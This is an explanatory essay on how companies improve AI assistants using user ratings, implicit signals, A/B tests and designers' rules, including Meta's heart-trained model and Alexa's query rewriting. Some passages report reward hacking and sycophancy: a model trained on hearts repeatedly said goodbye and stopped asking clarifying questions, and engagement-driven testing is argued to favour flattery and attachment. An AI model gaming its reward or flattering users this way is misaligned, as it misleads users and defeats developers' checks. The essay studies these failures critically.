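# User feedback and designers' judgement in improving AI assistants

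## What users' signals and designers' judgement each contribute

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Meta AI answer questions and carry out tasks in ordinary language. The companies that make them keep changing them long after launch, using both users' behaviour and designers' judgement to decide what needs changing. The companies log millions of ratings, retries, copied answers and return visits. Designers, who build an assistant and decide how it should behave, write rules for it, instruct paid raters and try out new versions themselves.

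Users' signals and designers' judgement often agree. When they don't, someone has to decide which to trust, and either can be wrong. Designers overlook faults that thousands of people encounter every day. Users cannot report errors they don't notice, and someone who has to ask a question about tax law may not be able to tell a wrong answer from a right one.

### The kinds of signal

Explicit feedback is a judgement that a user gives on purpose, such as pressing the thumbs-up under a pancake recipe. Implicit feedback is behaviour that the company interprets as a judgement. If the recipe serves eight and the user replies "no, for two people", the correction shows that the answer wasn't what the user wanted, even though the user never rated it.

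Most products can collect both explicit feedback and evidence of how users behave. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta trained its AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. It lists five signals: a heart, a thumbs-up, a thumbs-down, a written comment, and whether the user sent another message within ten minutes. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026) uses mouse movements and gaze to predict which answers a reader prefers. These mattered more to the prediction than the length of the answer, which is usually the strongest clue.

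Implicit signals are easy to misread. A user who sends another message may be engaged, or may be trying for the third time to get a straight answer. In *Learning through Discernment* (2026), a language model uses each user's reaction to score the assistant's attempt from 0 (wrong) to 100 (exactly right), but only when the reaction is a clear verdict. Sarcasm, hedging, silence, and thanks for the effort rather than the result count as unclear and get no score. This is a sensible precaution, but it excludes feedback from users who don't speak plainly.

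Signals also differ in how directly they measure what the company wants. If a programmer keeps a suggested line of code, the line was probably useful. A heart reaction shows that a user was pleased, while a visit the next day shows only that a user came back, but not why they did.

### Finding failures and tuning the model

A company can use accumulated user signals to find failures. People read the chats where something seems to have gone wrong and decide how to fix it. The company can also tune the model to score higher on the signals themselves. A misleading signal does far less harm when the company is looking for failures, because it wastes a reviewer's time rather than being trained into the model.

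Meta's character team, for instance, found in live traffic that its model often answered Hindi speakers in English. The fault was clear without a precise measure of users' dissatisfaction. The team built training data from the failures and cut the failure rate from 75% to 1.5% on a hard test set.

OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* contain examples of both uses. In June 2025, the company withdrew a version of its o4-mini model less than a week after release because automated monitoring had picked up more content flags. In January 2026, it shortened the default thinking time of GPT-5.2 Thinking, a model that reasons before it answers, after observing that users prefer faster responses. This change required only a new setting and no training. OpenAI runs experiments to balance speed against quality. This balance matters because users notice a delay at once but may never notice a mistake that a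 longer wait would have prevented.

In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) used users' reactions in two collections of chat logs both to study users and to train models. The reactions helped them understand when and why people give feedback, but gave mixed results as training material. Including the content of the feedback in training (for example, that the user wanted clarification) improved a model on short questions but not on longer, more complex ones.

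### From a logged signal to a changed model

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes nearly every step of one such change, to the model behind Meta AI. Users of that chatbot can press and hold a reply to give it a heart, and about one message in a thousand gets one. The researchers call the heart an implicit signal, but it is explicit feedback in the sense above because users give it on purpose.

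The researchers then labelled each logged reply 1 if it had a heart and 0 if it did not. They assembled a million labelled examples and raised the share of hearted replies to 10%, because at the natural rate almost all the labels in the training data would be 0.

With these labels they trained a reward model, a model that predicts how good an answer is. It takes up to ten turns of conversation and a reply, and outputs p, the probability that the user leaves a heart. Training adjusts the model to reduce a penalty, which is −log p if the user left a heart and −log(1 − p) if not, so a confident wrong prediction gets a large penalty. Other reward models learn from pairs of answers that a rater has compared. They give each answer a score r, and the chance that the rater picks A over B is 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)). That chance is 50% when the scores are equal and about 73% when A's score is one point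 higher.

A company that collects users' heart reactions still needs to predict them, because training produces many new answers that no user has seen and that must be scored immediately. A company with enough traffic can instead use a direct reward, which means showing new answers to live users, waiting for their reactions and training on those. This avoids the predictor's errors, but users have to put up with the half-trained model's answers.

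Meta's predictor was good at predicting changes in hearts but poor at telling factual replies from false ones. Across ten earlier versions of the assistant, its average score on 10,000 fixed prompts had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts that followed in live use.

The researchers then used reinforcement learning (RL), training that makes outputs with high reward more likely and outputs with low reward less likely. For each prompt, the model wrote four replies, and the researchers updated it on the best-scoring one, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. The reward combined hearts with scores from a helpfulness model, weighted 0.7, and a safety model, weighted 0.3, both built from the choices of paid annotators. The researchers compared three versions, in which hearts had a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3.

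The comparison was an A/B test, an experiment that gives different versions to randomly chosen groups of users and compares them on a chosen measure. Because assignment is random, the groups differ only by chance in age, language, mood and everything else, so a difference in the measure too large to be chance must come from the version. Each version answered at least a million prompts.

| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
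|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (baseline) | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

People tend to leave a heart when a chat ends warmly, and in the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get one. So the version trained most heavily on hearts sometimes said goodbye turn after turn to people who hadn't finished. Both heart-trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. This is reward hacking, which means scoring well on the reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure.

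Han and colleagues report up to 28% more hearts "while maintaining helpfulness and safety", but the 28% belongs to the version whose helpfulness score fell by 16%. The smaller gain, 9.7%, is uncertain. At one heart per thousand messages, a million prompts yield about 1,000 hearts, so the gain is about 97 hearts, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 7 to 187. Their calculation treats every prompt as independent, although they assigned users, not prompts, to versions, and a few users who give many hearts could account for a lot of the hearts. Analysing the results by user would probably widen the interval, perhaps enough to include zero.

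Without the A/B test, however, a company would have only the reward model's scores, and Nie and colleagues show that these can be badly wrong. They judge each new version by "breadth", roughly how regularly the average user engages, and "depth", how much engagement comes from those who engage at all. Depth isn't enough by itself, since a version that drove casual users away could raise it. On chats from live users, their reward model scored the replies of V12, their twelfth version, above those of its predecessor 70.7% of the time. The win rate for successful versions had been 50 to 65%. But in the live test, breadth hardly changed and depth fell by 2.9%. The team concluded that training had exploited the reward model's errors, and it now treats a win rate above 65% as a warning.

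If a version passes, the company releases it, logs the new chats, and starts the cycle again. The new chats are useful for training. When Meta's character team trained one model on prompts from its latest version's traffic and another on older prompts, the newer prompts produced 10.6% more depth.

### Who leaves a rating

Suppose an assistant has 1,000 chats in a day, and 100 of them are bad. Satisfied users rate 1% of the time, and dissatisfied users rate 3% of the time. The 900 good chats get 9 thumbs up, and the 100 bad ones get 3 thumbs down. A quarter of the ratings are negative, although only a tenth of the chats are bad.

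Twelve ratings are also very few, and the day could have brought one thumbs-down or six by chance. More data reduces this uncertainty. If a million chats with the same rating habits produce 9,000 thumbs up and 3,000 down, the margin of error falls from about 25 percentage points either way to less than one. But the estimate remains about 25% thumbs down, which is still wrong because collecting more ratings doesn't change users' rating habits.

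If a share b of chats is bad, and dissatisfied users are k times as likely to rate as satisfied ones, the negative share of ratings is kb/(kb + 1 − b). With b = 0.1 and k = 3, that share is 25%. It does not depend on the number of chats, so collecting more of them does not remove the bias. The bias can also make an assistant look better than it is. If unhappy users mostly leave without rating, and rate only a third as often as happy ones, the same assistant gets under 4% negative ratings.

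A defender of ratings can fairly reply that companies mostly use them to compare versions, not to count bad chats. As long as k stays the same, the version with more bad chats still gets the larger share of thumbs down, so thumbs can be useful in an A/B test. The comparison fails when a new version changes who rates. Suppose the new version fixes nothing but has a warmer tone, and satisfied users now rate 2% of the time. Thumbs up rise from 9 to 18, thumbs down stay at 3, and the negative share falls from 25% to 14%, although there are still 100 bad chats. Some of the extra hearts at Meta may have come about this way. The largest gains were in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship, where people already gave hearts most freely.

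*Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) formalizes the problem using the example of copying an answer. A copy happens only if the user is satisfied and also acts. The log records only whether both happened, so a missing copy may mean a bad answer or a good one that the user didn't need to paste anywhere. Hearts have the same problem. Of the million examples used for Meta's heart model, 900,000 were labeled 0, though most of those replies had probably displeased no one.

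The timing of ratings matters, as well as who gives them. Nie and colleagues found that users often skip the thumbs-up on a useful clarifying question and give it to the concrete answer that follows, so training on thumbs teaches a model to stop asking. Ratings also cluster at the end of a chat, where pleasantries and flattery are common. For these reasons, the team did not use thumbs, or the chance that a user keeps chatting, as a direct reward in RL. It used both to rank candidate training examples and took its main reward from paid annotators. Han and colleagues, at the same company, did train on hearts, though they used the other two rewards to limit the effect. Their model's excessive goodbyes give some support to the more cautious policy.

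Even ratings from every user would sometimes mislead, because people often react badly when an assistant correctly refuses a dangerous request. *WildReward* (2026) sorts users' replies into levels of satisfaction and trains a reward model on about 186,000 of them. It had to correct the labels for such refusals, which improved the model's results on safety tests. Han and colleagues tried to filter these cases out of their data with little success, and relied on the separate safety reward instead. In both projects, someone had to decide that the refusal was right despite the users' reactions.

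### The forms of designers' judgement

The most visible form of designers' judgement is a published set of behaviour rules, such as OpenAI's Model Spec. The current version dates from 29 October 2026, and OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* presents it as a reorganisation around underlying values. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists these as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, finds the new version close to the old one in philosophy and practice, and complains that many of the new examples have answers too obvious to help with hard cases.

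OpenAI dropped most of its detailed rules on style, and according to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), the aim is for style to follow users' preferences more. Under the approach described in OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026), tone could already adapt to hints from the user, while truthfulness could give way only to an explicit instruction. The Spec of that time also committed the company to optimising answers for the user's benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site", a commitment that still requires judgement about which time on site is beneficial.

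Anyone at OpenAI can propose a change to the rules, dozens of staff have contributed text, and public complaints regularly lead to revisions. Users therefore influence the rules as well as the training data, but people read each objection to the rules and decide whether it is a good one.

Anthropic's counterpart for its assistant, Claude, is *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), published on 21 January 2026. Anthropic writes mainly for the model, while OpenAI writes mainly for human readers. On its *Claude's Constitution* page, Anthropic calls the text the "final authority" on its vision for Claude and says it plays a crucial role in training. Both companies concede that their models don't always behave as the documents describe.

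Guidelines for paid raters are less visible and probably shape more of an assistant's everyday behaviour. Meta's annotators see a character's description, the conversation so far and one or more candidate replies. They say whether a reply refuses a harmless request or repeats a stock phrase, rank pairs of replies by how engaging they are, and rewrite poor ones. The designers choose those questions. When V12 overused emojis, the team changed the guidelines and the mix of training data, and later versions used fewer.

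Raters also make errors. Nie and colleagues had three annotators judge the same pairs and trained reward models on the results. When tested against single annotators' choices, the trained models were hardly more accurate than an untrained one, at around 59 to 60% for the type that scores one reply at a time. On pairs where all three annotators agreed, training raised accuracy from 67% to about 71%. Much of the disagreement was therefore noise, which asking more raters reduces. But asking more raters does not correct a mistake in the guidelines, because every rater will repeat it. Han and colleagues' strongest argument for listening to users is that trained annotators follow priorities that researchers set, while everyday users may have others.

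Expert testers, who work without a questionnaire, can notice things that nobody has yet devised a way to measure. OpenAI's staff spend time with each new model before launch in what the company calls "vibe checks", which are meant to catch what automated tests and A/B tests miss (quoted in Willison, 2025, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*). But such testers are few, and their unease is hard to weigh against favourable test results, as OpenAI found in April 2025 when it released a ChatGPT update that some of its testers had thought slightly off.

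### What to ask of each case

Whenever a company has changed an assistant based on users' signals, the same questions arise: what the company measured, who chose that measure, what independent check there was, and who was right where users and designers disagreed.

The researchers at Meta chose to use the hearts that users gave as a measure, and that choice needs to be examined separately. Han and colleagues admit that such a choice often begins with "vibes". They then checked hearts against retention, the share of users who return after a given time. Users whose rate of giving hearts was ten percentage points higher on their first day had 8% higher odds of being active in the second week. That is a correlation, and people who already like a chatbot may well both leave hearts and come back. Retention is also a company goal, so it can't be used to establish whether the answers were good.

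The independent checks were the helpfulness and safety scores, which came from annotators' choices, and the researchers' own reading of the replies. The researchers found the repeated goodbyes through that reading, and they were plainly right to see them as a problem, whatever the hearts indicated. The evidence doesn't settle whether the more cheerful tone was an improvement, because users rewarded it but nobody asked them whether the conversations had done them any good.

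## How often designers' ideas succeed when tested on users

Software companies ran A/B tests on websites for years before they had chatbots to test, and most of the designers' predictions about what users would do were wrong. Kohavi, Crook and colleagues (2009), in *Online Experimentation at Microsoft*, reported that only about a third of the ideas tested at Microsoft, all of which had passed internal review, improved the key measure they were built to improve. Another third made no detectable difference, and the rest made things worse.

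Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer (2022), in *A/B Testing Intuition Busters*, collected success rates from several companies. They define success as what the organisation believes is a true improvement in its main criterion, and warn that methods of counting successes vary.

| Organisation | Success rate | What lies behind the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 33% | Tests that improved the key measure |
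| Bing (Microsoft's search engine) | 15% | The same kind of test, in a mature product |
| Booking.com | 10% | Ideas that improved the company's measures |
| Google Ads | 10% | Experiments that led to a business change |
| Netflix | 10% | The company's view that 90% of what it tries is wrong |
| Airbnb search | 8% | Improvements in the main criterion |

The order of the lower rows means little, because an opinion about being wrong 90% of the time is hardly comparable with a count of tests. The drop in success rate from Microsoft as a whole to Bing is more believable, since earlier teams at Bing had presumably already found the easy improvements. Kohavi (2014) put the failure rate at Bing, "which is well optimized", at about 80 to 90%.

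Teams may also test mainly the ideas they doubt, which would lower the rates. Kohavi and colleagues accept this in their 2009 paper, but they point to Amazon, where testing every new feature was common practice and fewer than half succeeded. They also ran a contest in which people predicted the results of eight finished tests, each with three possible outcomes, and offered a polo shirt to anyone who got six right. More than 200 people entered and nobody won. The average score was 2.3, lower than the 2.7 or so expected from random guessing. The organisers wanted to humble their audience and may have picked surprising tests, so the contest probably understates how well people can predict results.

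Confident designers are often wrong about the effects of their ideas, but this doesn't mean their goals are bad. A team can be right to want people to find help pages faster and wrong about which button will do it. The rates also cover only ideas that suit this kind of test, such as changes to a page's layout or wording, according to a book from O'Reilly. A click count won't show whether an assistant should tell a user that their business plan is poor.

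### How a company reads an A/B test

In *Power Analysis is Essential*, Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues (2026) re-examined a published test of whether rounded buttons attract more clicks than square ones. The square button got 32 clicks in 445 visits (7.19%) and the rounded one got 53 in 474 (11.18%), a difference of 3.99 percentage points.

Chance alone would produce some difference between the groups. The standard error, the typical size of this chance variation, is √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂), where p is each group's click rate and n its size. Here it is about 1.9 points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the observed difference, from 0.27 to 7.71 points. Since the interval excludes zero, the rounded button is the winner by the usual rule, with 55% more clicks in relative terms.

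The researchers then repeated the comparison on the website of SeaWorld Orlando, a theme park, with about 1.45 million users in each group. 47.13% of users clicked a square button and 47.21% a rounded one. The 95% interval for the difference runs from roughly −0.04 to 0.19 percentage points, which includes zero, so the test gives no good reason to prefer either shape. The differences on two Norwegian shopping sites were similarly tiny. The sites and buttons differed from those in the original test, but that hardly explains why the relative gain shrank from 55% to 0.16%.

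The first test was far too small. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference δ, each group needs about 16σ²/δ² users, where σ² is the variance of the measure (p(1 − p) for a yes-or-no measure with rate p). With a click rate of 7.19%, detecting a 2% relative change takes about 516,000 users per group. With fewer than 500, a version can win only if the measured difference is large, and if the true effect is small, a difference that large is mostly luck. Rare signals need even more data. At Meta's rate of one heart per thousand replies, detecting a 10% change would take about 1.6 million replies per version.

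Some ideas that win a test have no real effect, even when the test is the right size. Suppose a company tests 1,000 ideas, of which 100 work, and detects 80 of those. Of the 900 that do nothing, 2.5% look like improvements by chance, which adds about 22 false winners, or about 22% of all winners. *False Discovery in A/B Testing*, an analysis of 2,766 experiments on a commercial platform, similarly estimates that 18 to 25% of significant results are false at the usual 5% threshold.

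Experienced practitioners were rather good at predicting how large an effect could plausibly be. Before any of the new button results were in, Kohavi and colleagues polled 87 practitioners who had each worked on more than ten A/B tests. Their median forecast was a gain of 0.1%, and the best estimate from the three large tests combined was 0.21%. The respondents were volunteers, and sceptics may have been more willing to answer. Still, their forecast was much closer to the combined estimate than the published result was, and a company that listened to them would have asked for a bigger test.

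### When users go missing from a test

A comparison is fair only if the groups are still random when they are analysed. A sample ratio mismatch is a gap between the planned and counted sizes of the groups that is too large to be due to chance. The 445 and 474 visits in the button test don't suggest a mismatch, because an even split of 919 visits often comes out that uneven. But a study of online advertisements by the same researchers was meant to have an even split, and one design got 65,495 views while the other got 83,331. Each figure is almost 9,000 from the midpoint, when chance would typically move it by about 200. Google's advertising system had been choosing who saw each design, so the two audiences weren't comparable.

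A sample ratio mismatch, where the split of users between versions differs from the planned one, can reverse a test's result. Microsoft's *Diagnosing Sample Ratio Mismatch in A/B Testing* describes a test on the MSN website that raised the number of cards in a rotating display from 12 to 16. The change increased engagement, but the test first showed a decrease because some people used the longer display so much that a filter for automated traffic misclassified them as bots and removed them from the data. The team found the increase after fixing the filter. In one analysis, about 6% of Microsoft's tests had a mismatch, and the company now checks for one before showing a team any results.

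Something similar could easily happen with an assistant. If a new version is slow to start and impatient users close the window before the log records them, the data will contain only the patient ones, whose ratings may make the slow version look good. Comparing the group sizes would reveal this, but not a change in who leaves ratings, because users who leave no rating are still counted.

### A successful test of a bad product

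Even a large, well-run test can mislead if it measures the wrong thing. Kohavi, Deng and colleagues (2012), in *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments*, describe a bug that gave some Bing users very poor search results. Queries per user rose by over 10% and revenue per user by over 30%, because people had to search again to find what they wanted and the advertisements looked better beside bad results. Query share and revenue were among the executives' top goals, so the bug looked like a large improvement by those measures.

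To find a better measure, the team split the number of queries into three factors:

queries per month = users per month × sessions per user × queries per session

The company decides how many users see each version, so the experiment's design fixes the first factor, the number of users. The number of queries per session should fall if people find answers faster, but it also falls when they give up. The team therefore made sessions per user a key part of its criterion, reasoning that satisfied users come back more often. It would have preferred to count completed tasks but had no good way to identify them in the logs.

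Bing therefore adopted return visits as protection against a misleading measure. Daniel Paleka, an AI safety researcher, argued in late 2025 that return visits are also misleading for language models. Companies update chatbots and coding agents constantly, and a change meant for one situation can alter answers everywhere, so they try updates on a sample of users and release those that do well. Paleka thinks they mostly check retention and engagement, because helpfulness is harder to measure and less closely tied to earnings. As a result, they keep the updates that retain users, in a process much like natural selection. Real improvements in helpfulness would pass these tests, but they are hard to make. It is easier to make a model agree with the user, end each answer with another question, avoid admitting ignorance, or encourage emotional attachment.

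Paleka mostly infers what companies measure rather than documenting it. The evidence about OpenAI is suggestive. The company bought Statsig, which makes A/B testing software, in September 2025, and it tracks hourly retention when looking for faults in Codex, its coding agent. But its published rules reject optimising for time on site that doesn't benefit users. The evidence is stronger for Meta's AI characters, whose developers openly judge versions by engagement, and for Chai, a chatbot company that has reported retention gains from training on engagement.

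Paleka concedes that one test supplies at most a single bit of information, whether or not to release a change, and doubts that such testing had shaped models much by then. But the effects of small selections add up. Kohavi and colleagues note that 250 experiments on Airbnb's search over a year and a half raised bookings by 6% in total, and that the average successful one contributed 0.3%, which implies about twenty successes. If an assistant's user retention grew through twenty changes of that size, and a few of them worked by making it slightly more flattering, someone testing any one of those few might not notice the flattery.

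The argument matters most where users can't recognise a bad answer. People notice useless search results within seconds and can go to a competitor, but someone who gets agreeable but wrong advice about a lease may come back content the next day. A general assistant acts as both search engine and adviser, and retention is a reasonable measure of the first role but a much weaker measure of the second.

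### What other measures would cost

An alternative is to measure whether the user's task succeeded. This works for code that can be tested, but it is much harder for advice about a marriage, because the log contains no record of whether the advice helped. A company that measured only checkable tasks would be basing its decisions on a small part of what people use its assistant for.

Asking users directly captures more, but few answer, and their answers depend on the form's design. When Microsoft's Office Online site replaced a yes-or-no rating with five stars, the number of responses fell by over 80%, and the team took eight months to detect the problem and replace the new version. Users who enjoy flattery may also rate it highly, so ratings could have the same main fault as retention.

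A company could instead pay experts to grade a sample of answers. Suppose 80% of answers are good and the company wants to detect a rise to 81%. By the formula above, it needs about 25,600 graded answers for each version. At five minutes each, that is more than 2,100 hours of expert time per version. Grading with a language model would cost far less, but someone would have to check its grades, and training a version to score well on them risks reward hacking.

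Measuring later outcomes takes time. For a test of video advertisements, MSN spent two weeks identifying a group of users and another six tracking whether they returned. A company that updates its assistant every few weeks would replace the version it was testing before a test that long ended. Measuring more important outcomes can also require more users than are available. *Trustworthy A/B Patterns and the Winner’s Curse* (Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues, 2026) reports eight tests with a median of 2.4 million users that still couldn't measure purchases or revenue well enough, so the researchers used substitutes such as clicks and items added to a basket.

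An easier compromise is to keep retention as the main measure and add guardrail metrics, which *A dirty dozen* (Colyer, 2017) describes as measures that a team doesn't want to worsen significantly when it releases a change. Bing, for example, uses page loading time. An assistant's guardrails might include factual accuracy and how often it endorses a plainly bad plan. Each guardrail needs its own data and a limit, and it protects only against a harm that someone has foreseen.

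A company can also avoid basing the decision on any single metric. At Google, experienced engineers and data scientists review the evidence for every proposed change to Search. In 2023, Google ran 16,871 experiments on live Search traffic and launched 4,781 changes. Such reviews require many skilled people, and they make the final decision depend again on designers' judgement, which the testing was meant to correct.

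Designers also need judgement at the start of a test, to choose what to measure. When MSN considered adding three shopping offers to its home page, the advertising team expected them to bring in tens of thousands of dollars a day. A 12-day test on 5% of the page's US users found that clicks and page views each fell by 0.35%. To compare that loss with the expected income, Kohavi and colleagues estimated the value of a click in two ways, which gave similar answers. By both estimates, the lost clicks were worth more than the offers would earn, so MSN dropped the idea. That decision depended on the staff's valuation of a click as well as on users' behaviour, and MSN would have added the offers if the valuation had been low enough.

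## Alexa: learning corrections from users who rephrase

The record of a conversation with a voice assistant often shows whether it did what the user wanted. If someone asks for a song, says "stop" and asks again in other words, the first attempt probably failed. Around the start of 2019, Amazon began using such exchanges to correct its voice assistant, Alexa, automatically. *Feedback-Based Self-Learning in Large-Scale Conversational AI Agents* (Ponnusamy, Roshan Ghias and colleagues, 2020) describes how the system worked.

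Scientific American's *How Alexa Learns* explained in 2019 that Alexa's users don't usually rate its answers, but they do interrupt it and rephrase their requests. Amazon had little else to learn from. Interrupting and rephrasing are both implicit feedback in the sense used above, although Ponnusamy and colleagues call an interruption explicit.

Alexa's speech recognition turned a spoken request into text, then a language-understanding system turned the text into a command. Either stage could fail, and users made mistakes too. The new system sat between the two stages. It looked up the text in a table and, if it found an entry, passed on a different wording that had worked for other people. It didn't ask the user to confirm the change, because the researchers thought the question would itself annoy people.

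| Request as text | Rewrite | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| play maj and dragons | play imagine dragons | Fixed a speech-recognition error |
| play sirius x. m. chill | play channel fifty three on sirius x. m. | Replaced a station name with a channel number that worked |
| don't ever play that song again | thumbs down this song | Replaced a phrase that Alexa couldn't interpret |
| play island ninety point five | play island ninety eight point five | Fixed the user's own mistake |
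| play swaggy playlist | shuffle my songs | Bad: lost what the user asked for |
| play carter five by lil wayne | play carter four by lil wayne | Bad: chose a different album |

### From logs to a table of corrections

The researchers divided three months of anonymised logs from millions of customers into sessions. Each session contained one customer's requests to one device, and a gap of more than 45 seconds started a new session. They then replaced the wording of each request with Alexa's interpretation of it, which consisted of a domain (such as music), an intent (such as playing something) and details such as a title. "Play Despicable Me" and "put on Despicable Me" have the same interpretation. There were about a million interpretations, few enough that many recurred across customers.

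Every session ended in either success or failure. A session failed if it ended with the user saying "stop" or giving up after Alexa replied that it couldn't find something. Otherwise it counted as a success. Amazon Science's *How we taught Alexa to correct her own defects* gives the example of a user letting a song play for a substantial time. That is reasonable evidence of success, but a user who puts up with the wrong song also counts as satisfied.

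The researchers combined the sessions into a Markov chain, a model in which the chance of each next step depends only on the current one. They estimated these chances by counting how often customers moved from one interpretation to another. The chain stopped at success or failure, which were its "absorbing" states.

For a request s and a possible rewrite t, the system calculated:

chance of success through t = N(s, t) × P(success | t)

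P(success | t) is how often t led directly to success. N(s, t) is the average number of times that a session starting at s reaches t. If Q is the table of one-step probabilities between interpretations, Q² gives the two-step probabilities. Adding these up over every number of steps gives N = I + Q + Q² + … = (I − Q)⁻¹, where the identity matrix I covers zero steps. The system picked the t with the highest result and left the request unchanged if that t was s itself.

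Ponnusamy and colleagues illustrate this with three sessions in which customers wanted the album *Despicable Me* but Alexa interpreted the title as "stickable me". Four things could follow that first interpretation, each with a 25% chance: the same interpretation again, either of two other wrong ones, or failure. Both of the other wrong interpretations always led to the right album, which always led to success.

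A user therefore has a 1/2 chance of moving directly to one of the two interpretations that lead to the album. Repeating the request once before moving on adds 1/4 × 1/2 = 1/8, repeating it twice adds 1/32, and so on, for a total of 2/3. Since the right album always succeeded, the chance of success through it is 2/3 × 1 = 2/3. The original interpretation never led directly to success, so its chance was 0, and the system learned to replace it with the album.

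The 2/3 is the share of users who eventually reached the album without help. It doesn't predict how often the rewrite will work, because a rewrite goes directly to the album and skips the failed attempts. The other third gave up, and since nobody knows whether they wanted the same album, it is sensible to count them against the rewrite, as the formula does.

### Why the system needed many users

One person's second request is weak evidence of what they meant by their first. A user who fails to turn on the television and then asks for a lamp may have changed their mind. But suppose 1,000 people say something that Alexa transcribes as "play maj and dragons". If 400 of them then ask for Imagine Dragons, while the rest give up or ask for a hundred different things, Imagine Dragons stands out as the likely correction. The researchers therefore required a minimum number of customers and interactions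 before they trusted a pattern.

Pooling data from many users removes errors that vary from user to user, but it can strengthen an error that many people share. If Alexa can't find an obscure song and many frustrated listeners settle for the same current hit, their second request looks like a correction of the first.

Pooling also can't correct a request whose meaning depends on the household. *Personalized Query Rewriting in Conversational AI Agents* (Roshan-Ghias, Mathialagan et al., 2020) gives the example of "laundry room on", which Alexa transcribed as "launch room on". The user's own history can help here, because it contains successful requests about a laundry room and none about a launch room. The researchers gave a neural network four weeks of each user's successful smart-home requests. When they tuned it so that 90% of its rewrites were right, it found 42% of the corrections that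 users had made themselves. A version without the history couldn't reach 90% at any setting.

### How well it worked

Ponnusamy and colleagues asked annotators to judge 5,679 pairs of requests and rewrites. The rewrites were 93.4% accurate, and those that improved the user's experience outnumbered those that made it worse by 12.0 to 1. On the same requests, a neural network that the researchers had trained on pairs of failed requests and successful rephrasings was only 55.2% accurate.

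The gap is some evidence for pooling, because the network was given each distinct pair only once, whereas the Markov chain recorded how often users made each change. But the test included only requests that the chain had rewritten, which favoured the chain. The network could try to rewrite any request, including new ones, while the chain could not rewrite requests that few people had made.

In an A/B test lasting more than two weeks, rewriting requests reduced the defect rate by over 30% compared with leaving them alone. Three months after launch, the team counted the distinct rewrites that had made a statistically significant difference, and found 11.8 good ones for each bad one. This ratio is close to the annotators' estimate, which is reassuring because the two figures came from different evidence. By January 2020, the system was correcting millions of requests a week.

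In a longer version of the paper, under the same title, Ponnusamy, Roshan Ghias and colleagues (2021) add a nine-week trial. Users made one extra request for every two corrections, which the researchers interpret as greater engagement. Extra queries had been a symptom of bad results at Bing, but defects fell at the same time in this trial, so their interpretation is more plausible.

Amazon meant the system to replace two kinds of manual work. In the first, engineers write a rule for each known error, which is slow, and the rules go out of date. In the second, annotators write down what users should have said, and engineers retrain the models on these corrections, which is expensive at Alexa's scale. Users were doing much of this work for free when they rephrased their requests. They also knew things an engineer would have to look up, such as the channel number of a satellite radio station.

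The researchers compared the system with a neural network and with no rewriting, but not with handwritten rules or human annotators. Their case against rules and annotators therefore rests on cost and speed. The system confused two Lil Wayne albums, a mistake that a person writing rules would probably have avoided.

### Wrong corrections and the check on them

One of the two main types of bad rewrite replaced a specific request with a vague one, such as "shuffle my songs". This happened when a request kept failing and users tried many alternatives, so a generic command was the only thing their sessions had in common. The researchers thought simple rules, or another model to rank the candidate rewrites, could fix this.

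The others changed what the user was asking for, usually because the content wasn't available yet. While Alexa couldn't play *Carter V*, users asked for *Carter IV* instead, and the system learned the substitution. Once *Carter V* became available, the rewrite kept users from getting it. Such errors are hard to detect automatically because good rewrites often change a title or artist too.

To find them, the team compared how often users had trouble with a rewrite and with the original request. If the rewrite was significantly worse, the team put it on a blocklist. In the 2021 version, this check ran every four hours, while the search for new rewrites ran once a day. After *Carter V* became available, the original request would start to succeed, and the check would eventually remove the rewrite.

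The check sometimes had little data, as one of the researchers' examples shows. For "play walk hard by dewey cox", the original wording caused trouble in 6 of 8 cases, and the rewrite, which dropped the artist's name, in 8 of 24. The test for harm gave a p-value of 0.98, and Ponnusamy and colleagues conclude that the rewrite was significantly better. But 0.98 for harm corresponds to about 0.02 for benefit, which misses their own threshold of 0.01. The figures show only that there was no good reason to remove the rewrite. Since the system kept rewrites unless it had strong evidence against them, a bad rewrite of a rare request could remain in use for a long time.

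The team therefore added a model that predicted trouble from features such as the intent and the title, so evidence about one rewrite could count towards similar ones. For example, it predicted that shortening "play happier by d. j. marshmello" to "play happier" would raise the rate of trouble from 31% to 61%, enough to remove the rewrite. The filter was weak overall. Annotators judged 6.4% of distinct rewrites to be bad, and the system removed only 12.9% of those. A quarter of the rewrites it removed had been fine. The researchers say the figures would look better if they weighted common requests more heavily.

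Ponnusamy and colleagues acknowledge that a rewrite can help most users and still make things worse for people with less common preferences. The basic comparison used to check the system would also miss this problem, because it averages results across users. Amazon Science calls twelve valid substitutions for each invalid one "a trade-off worth making". For music it probably was, because a user who gets the wrong song can stop it within seconds. The same ratio would be harder to accept for purchases or door locks.

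### The human work that remained

People still did a good deal of work on the system, which Amazon presented as learning without human involvement. Annotators labelled the data used to build the model that detected trouble. That model supplied both the main result of the A/B test and the evidence for the blocklist. Annotators also judged a new sample of traffic every week, and engineers investigated whenever the system's own measures changed sharply.

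Designers had also made the basic decisions: that 45 seconds separates one attempt from the next, that silence after an answer means success, and that a rewrite stays in use until evidence shows that it does harm. Users' behaviour supplied the individual corrections but couldn't determine these rules.

### When corrections change the data

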